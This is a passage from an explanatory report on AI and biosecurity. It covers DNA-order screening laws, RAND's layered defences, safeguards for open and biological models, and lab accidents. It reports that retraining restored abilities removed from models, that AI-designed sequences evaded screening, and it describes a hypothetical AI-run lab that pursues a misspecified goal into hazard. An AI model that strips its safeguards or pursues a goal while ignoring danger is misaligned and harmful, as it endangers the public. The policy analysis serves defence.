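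In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones in general ability. The lag in biology could be shorter or longer. If it is about the same, a safeguard on the best closed model delays a determined attacker by roughly four months, unless open-weight developers also keep the dangerous ability out of their models. Four months might be enough to update the software that checks DNA orders, but it is too short to stockpile respirators for a country.

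Developers could try to build safeguards that survive tampering. Guerra says researchers have done some work on this, but that it is unclear whether they will ever succeed. For now, the most important decision is whether to publish the model, because the developer can't recall it afterwards.

None of this proves that publishing a model makes an attack more likely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats it as an open question whether such a model adds anything to published research and search tools. Open-weight models also have benefits, since researchers can study them freely and organisations can run them without depending on another company.

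### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for looking outside the model in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that whether an answer does harm depends on who receives it, what that person does with it and what defences stand in the way. The model has little of this information.

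One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples was fraudulent email. A fraudster can ask a model for a persuasive message that looks like ordinary marketing, then add a harmful link afterwards. A model that refused to write such messages would be useless to honest businesses. An email provider is better placed to stop the fraud because it can examine the link and the sender. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, and that anyone testing a model should ask how much it adds to what people could already do.

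In biology, the DNA supplier is the equivalent of the email provider. Consistent with this, Kapoor signed the June 2026 letter calling for mandatory screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also treats risk as dependent on context. It rates protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a higher one if the user can also get DNA made.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can certify a model as safe in every user's hands, but that isn't a reason to leave safeguards out of the model. Road safety depends on drivers and weather as well as cars, and manufacturers still fit brakes. A company can also learn some of the missing context by checking who its users are, as Anthropic does for life scientists who want fewer restrictions.

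The argument is also stronger for email than for pandemics, because a failure to stop a pandemic can do far more harm. Some people lose money when an email filter misses one fraudulent message in a hundred, but millions could die if an attacker finds the one DNA supplier in a hundred that doesn't screen its orders. Whether to rely mainly on defences outside the model therefore depends on how complete those defences are, and they currently have large gaps.

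### How DNA suppliers check orders

*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, says synthetic DNA is currently the most promising place to intervene. Suppliers can see from an order what the customer wants and who they are, and can refuse it before shipping anything. This also works against someone who has never used AI.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how DNA suppliers like his company screen orders. The supplier compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other hazards. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use, then decides whether to make the DNA.

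Neither DNA suppliers nor chatbots can tell for certain what a person intends. But few people have a good reason to order genetic material from a dangerous pathogen, so a supplier can have someone investigate each order. Questions to chatbots about viruses are far more common, since any biology student might ask one.

Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may get the sale. Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory. His company would benefit if less careful competitors had to bear the same costs, but that doesn't make him wrong about the incentive to skip screening.

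Screening systems that look for similarity to known hazards have also missed some AI-designed sequences. The researchers who found this disclosed it responsibly, and revised systems detected the designs substantially better. Researchers later evaluated four screening systems and found that some recently updated tools could detect the proteins of concern, but warned that advances in AI design would soon require stronger tools.

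### The law on screening

The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, replacing the 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy any synthetic DNA and RNA they use from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

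The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from commercial suppliers. The machine must reject any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, except in limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

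Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. Batalis had criticized a similar gap in American research rules, but the gap matters more here because terrorists are unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers that sell to both federally and privately funded customers may find it easier to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's role depends on available funding.

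Congress could close this gap. Cotton and Klobuchar's Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that it would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. The House has a second bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill was law on 12 November 2026, when NTI urged Congress to combine them and cover every supplier. A California bill would impose similar requirements within the state, though Gammack worries that different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

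Other governments are taking similar steps. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to follow them. That seems plausible for large suppliers, but an attacker would presumably look for a supplier that didn't need American business.

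### RAND's nine measures

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) sets out a way to combine the two approaches. It concentrates on the worst cases, which Guerra described in a RAND podcast (2026) as events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. COVID-19 has about seven million confirmed deaths, so ten times that would be roughly 70 million.

RAND groups its nine measures by purpose. Sorting them by who would have to do most of the work gives a different picture:

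| Who would do most of the work | Measures |
|---|---|
| AI developers, including universities | Three that restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and access schemes for sensitive ones; one that monitors the use of models in real time |
| Biology suppliers | One that expands the screening of products and customers |
| Governments | Three that deter attacks, through early warning, tracing the attacker and a rapid response to outbreaks; one that shares warning signs among companies, agencies and countries |

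AI developers would carry out many of the measures, but the number of measures shows little about how much each would reduce the risk. The assignment of measures to different groups is also approximate. For example, companies would have to supply many of the warning signs even if a government agency collected them.

RAND favors using so many measures because attackers differ. Restricting access to information or materials might stop someone with little money or training. A state might get past every restriction, so RAND puts more hope in persuading it that an attack would fail or be traced back to it.

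Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people try to use AI in an attack, and safeguards in the models stop 80 of them. If screening stops 80 per cent of typical attackers, it would leave four of the other 20 if they were typical too. But the people who got past the models probably have more skill or money than the rest, so screening might stop only half of them, leaving ten. In any plan with several layers of defence, a later layer helps less than its success rate suggests if the people who reach it are unusually capable.

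Detection is meant to help with the more capable attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints RAND's summary, explains that someone might use several models and approach several suppliers without raising an alarm at any one of them. An organisation with all the records might notice the pattern. Companies would have to share information about their customers with it, and most of those customers would be ordinary scientists, so it would need strict limits on what it collected and who could see it.

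Deterrence does little against people who want a catastrophe and don't care whether they get caught. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* points out that RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, which is close to Snyder-Beattie's idea of deterrence by denial.

RAND warns that some measures will take years to build and that several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. If she is right, governments still have time for the slower measures, but only if they start before the danger is obvious.

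### Biological AI models

Biological AI models are a hard case for both sides, because developers have few ways to control them and screening is most likely to miss the models' most unusual designs. Many of these models come from universities and research institutes, which usually publish their work so that others can use it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The Centre examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, which suggests that developers seldom consider misuse when they decide what to publish.

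The methods that make a chatbot refuse don't transfer well to protein and genome models. A language model can learn to recognise a request for help with a weapon and decline it. A protein or genome model typically works with biological sequences instead of conversation, and nothing in a sequence shows what the user wants it for.

Developers therefore rely heavily on leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a large genome model, excluded viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers later restored a modest amount of the missing ability through further training. Researchers have also tried to make published models harder to retrain, but informed attackers could still recover some of what the developers had tried to block. Both methods make misuse harder without ruling it out.

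Vaccine researchers may also need the missing data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool that predicts how deadly or contagious an emerging virus is. The tool could guide vaccine development or help someone design a more harmful variant. NTI proposes deciding who may use each tool according to how dangerous it is.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) also argue for checks on users. They say filters suit biology badly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They propose three tiers of checks, modelled on the money-laundering rules that require banks to identify their customers. A university can check users only while it runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the parameters, it can't control who uses them, just as an AI company can't control who uses an open-weight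 chatbot.

Restrictions would fall mostly on honest scientists. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, argues that restrictions should be proportionate to the risk, because the same tools matter for vaccines, agriculture and precision medicine. Guerra would restrict only the data most open to misuse. She told Axios that drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the open data and tools from universities worry her more. Even under a well-designed scheme, a graduate student at a little-known university might have trouble proving that they deserve access.

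AI companies may gain more influence over this work. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company withheld protein design and some other research abilities from general users of its most capable model. If most people come to use biological models through agents like this, the company that runs the agent can check those users even when the underlying tool is public, though specialists could still use the tool directly.

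Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose a more direct link between the two fields. Design tools would keep verifiable records of the work done with them, and DNA suppliers would try out a voluntary system for submitting those records. The records could give a supplier some of the context that a sequence lacks. But Berke and colleagues warn that few institutions have the capacity to review the records and act on them, and they recommend settling how the system would be governed before spending more on the technology.

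### Accidents in AI-assisted laboratories

Most proposals for AI and biology assume that someone wants to do harm. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues for more attention to accidents. If AI makes biological work faster and easier, more people will do more ambitious experiments, and the number of accidents may rise even if each experiment is no more dangerous than before.

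GovAI is particularly concerned about what it calls grey-zone laboratories, which include hobbyists, newcomers and groups with little money that handle dangerous material on the margins of the usual safety rules. They don't appear to mean harm, so a filter that looks for malicious requests might let their requests through, even though they could cause the same outbreak as an attacker.

Laboratories run by AI raise a problem from AI safety in the narrow sense. An AI system chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the system uses the results to choose the next ones. If its instructions reward one property of a microbe without penalizing danger, it might produce something hazardous that nobody wanted. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the same kind of mistake when it knocks over a vase. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* stresses that nobody has yet observed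 such a failure in a real laboratory, and that the concern comes mostly from research on other AI systems.

GovAI proposes four first steps. Laboratories would have to show that they meet biosafety standards before using AI models with high-risk biological abilities. A central registry would record accidents and near misses, filling part of the gap that Manheim found in AI. Insurers, funders and investors would take safety standards into account. Automated laboratories would have rules for physical containment and for when to stop an experiment for human review.

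The first step might lead a small laboratory that can't afford certification to use an open-weight model, which doesn't require it, and continue with less oversight than before. GovAI, which emphasizes accidents, acknowledges that they are frequent in laboratories but usually less serious than misuse, and that biosafety can't replace measures against deliberate attacks. But many measures help with both. For example, a laboratory that keeps track of its dangerous material is less likely to lose it by mistake and more likely to notice a theft.

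### Who takes responsibility

Neither AI safety nor biosecurity has fully taken on biological AI models or automated laboratories. The AI companies' safety frameworks cover only their own models. Biosecurity has experience with laboratories and materials, but its rules mostly cover physical things rather than published models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds no standard thresholds for dangerous abilities in models and no binding system for verifying either DNA synthesis or access to models.

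Joint teams are becoming more common, though. Guerra's group at RAND includes biosecurity specialists, AI engineers and policy analysts, and she previously helped the US government build its capacity to test AI models for national security risks. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (RAND, 2025) describes a workshop, mainly about AI safety institutes, that RAND and NTI held in Paris for biosecurity experts, AI developers and officials. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on another workshop, held with an organisation called Helena.

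Older biosecurity bodies are also taking up AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its biodefence programme after a meeting in June 2026. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* lists the government investments the commission wants, including testing and safeguards for AI models as well as disease surveillance and better DNA screening.

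Most of these groups can only give advice. RAND can recommend that a university restrict a model, and GovAI can recommend a registry of accidents, but neither can enforce its recommendations. NIST probably comes closest to being a body with practical duties in both fields. It houses the government centre that tests AI models, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and under the November policy it will also test the software that screens DNA orders. But neither duty gives it authority over a university that decides to publish a biological AI model.
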